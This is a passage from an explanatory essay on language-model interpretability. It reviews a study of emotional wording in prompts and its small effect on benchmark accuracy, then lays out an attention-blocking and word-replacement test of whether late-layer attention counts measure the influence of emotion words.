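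If emotional wording usually had large effects on what models do, a rough measure might be enough to detect them. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how large the effects are by putting a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before unchanged questions from six benchmarks.

Adding an emotional sentence usually changed accuracy little. On GSM8K, a collection of math problems, four models answered between 93.9 and 95.0 percent correctly without the added sentence. Across the models and six emotions, adding it changed accuracy by −1.8 to +0.5 percentage points. Rewording the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Researchers who compare an emotional question with a differently worded neutral one could therefore mistake the effect of rewording for an effect of emotion.

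The effects varied more on SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's intentions and reactions, but no emotion helped or hurt consistently. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am very afraid" or "I am extremely afraid" also made little difference on medical exam questions. Sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

Small averages can hide larger effects on individual questions. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose one of the six emotions for each question. On five benchmarks, its choices did at least as well as the average over fixed emotions, and often better. But in any set of six different sentences, each might help with different questions. To show that emotion causes the improvement, they would also have to let the network choose among six neutral sentences.

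Reichman and colleagues found a much larger gap between neutral and angry passages, but it isn't directly comparable because the model in their study had to understand the emotional text itself. Accuracy also doesn't capture everything that emotion might change. A model could solve a frightened student's math problem just as well but explain the answer more gently.

### A test of the attention count

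Suppose a researcher thinks that fear in users' messages makes a model advise more caution. A suitable measure would be the share of sampled replies that advise waiting, as judged by people who see only the replies. Checking whether replies repeat the emotion word would be a poor test, because late attention might just copy the word.

The researcher would write at least three versions of each message, all ending with the same question, such as "Should I sign the lease on Monday?"

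| Version | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Emotional wording | "I'm terrified about the move." |
| Emotional situation without emotion words | "I lay awake all night after we agreed on the move." |
| Neutral | "I made a list after we agreed on the move." |

Comparing the first and third versions gives an estimate of the effect of emotion. If the second version has almost the same effect as the first, the model responds to emotional situations even without emotion words. Another neutral version would show how much the outcome changes with wording alone.

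The next step is to compare emotion words with other words that receive the same attention. In one copy of the emotional message, the researcher replaces the emotion words $E$ with neutral ones. In another, they replace neutral words $M$ that had equal attention weights in the final layers and similar positions in the sentence. If $y$ is the share of replies that advise waiting, the difference is

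$$D=y(x_{-M})-y(x_{-E})$$

Suppose 60 percent of replies to the original messages advise waiting. Replacing the emotion words lowers the share to 45 percent, and replacing the matched neutral words lowers it to 57 percent, so $D$ is 12 points. Because replacement can produce odd sentences, the researcher should repeat the comparison, deleting the words instead.

Blocking attention then shows at what depth the model still needs to read the emotion words. For each layer $\ell$, the researcher prevents all later positions from attending to these words from that layer to the last. This also keeps later layers from compensating. The share of the words' effect that disappears is

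$$S_\ell=\frac{y(x)-y(x;\,E\text{ blocked from layer }\ell)}{y(x)-y(x_{-E})}$$

Suppose that blocking from layer 29 onward in a 32-layer model lowers the share from 60 to 59 percent. $S_{29}$ is then 1/15, or about 7 percent, so attention to the emotion words in the last four layers would account for very little of those words' effect. Blocking attention to the matched neutral words in the same layers would show how much of that small change comes from the blocking itself.

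The researcher should choose the smallest effect worth reporting before running the test. Here it could be 10 percentage points for $D$ and half of the words' effect for the last four layers. With 200 messages and a standard deviation of 30 points in the differences between conditions, the 95 percent confidence interval for $D$ would extend about 4 points in each direction. To conclude that the effect is too small to matter, the researcher needs the whole interval to lie below 10 points, not just a statistically nonsignificant result.

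| Measurement | Would vindicate the count | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| $D$, emotion words compared with equally attended neutral words | At least 10 points | Clearly below 10 points |
| Blocking attention to emotion words in the last four layers | Removes at least half of their effect | Removes almost none of it |
| Top-k counts across messages, corrected for chance | Higher counts go with larger effects | Counts don't predict effects |

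Using the count as evidence of influence would be justified only if every test gave the result in the middle column. If $D$ is large but blocking the last layers changes nothing, emotional wording affected the advice, but the count measured attention in the wrong layers. If $D$ is near zero, the emotion words mattered no more than other words with the same attention, whatever the count was. If the first two tests succeed but the counts don't predict the effects, late attention matters, and counting words is a poor way to measure it.

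Even with the favorable outcome, attention weights wouldn't be a general measure of influence. If they were, the matched neutral words would have had the same effect as the emotion words, and $D$ would be zero.

Blocking attention only to the emotion words could also miss information that has moved to neighboring positions. If this block has little effect, the researcher should block attention to the whole opening sentence in the same layers. A large effect would then mean that late attention still brings in the emotion, but from tokens the count doesn't include.

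None of the studies described here includes this whole test. The experiments by Tak and colleagues suggest that blocking the last layers would make little difference when a model names an emotion. The result is harder to predict when a model writes advice or comfort, because the response takes many tokens and the model can read the user's message again at each one.
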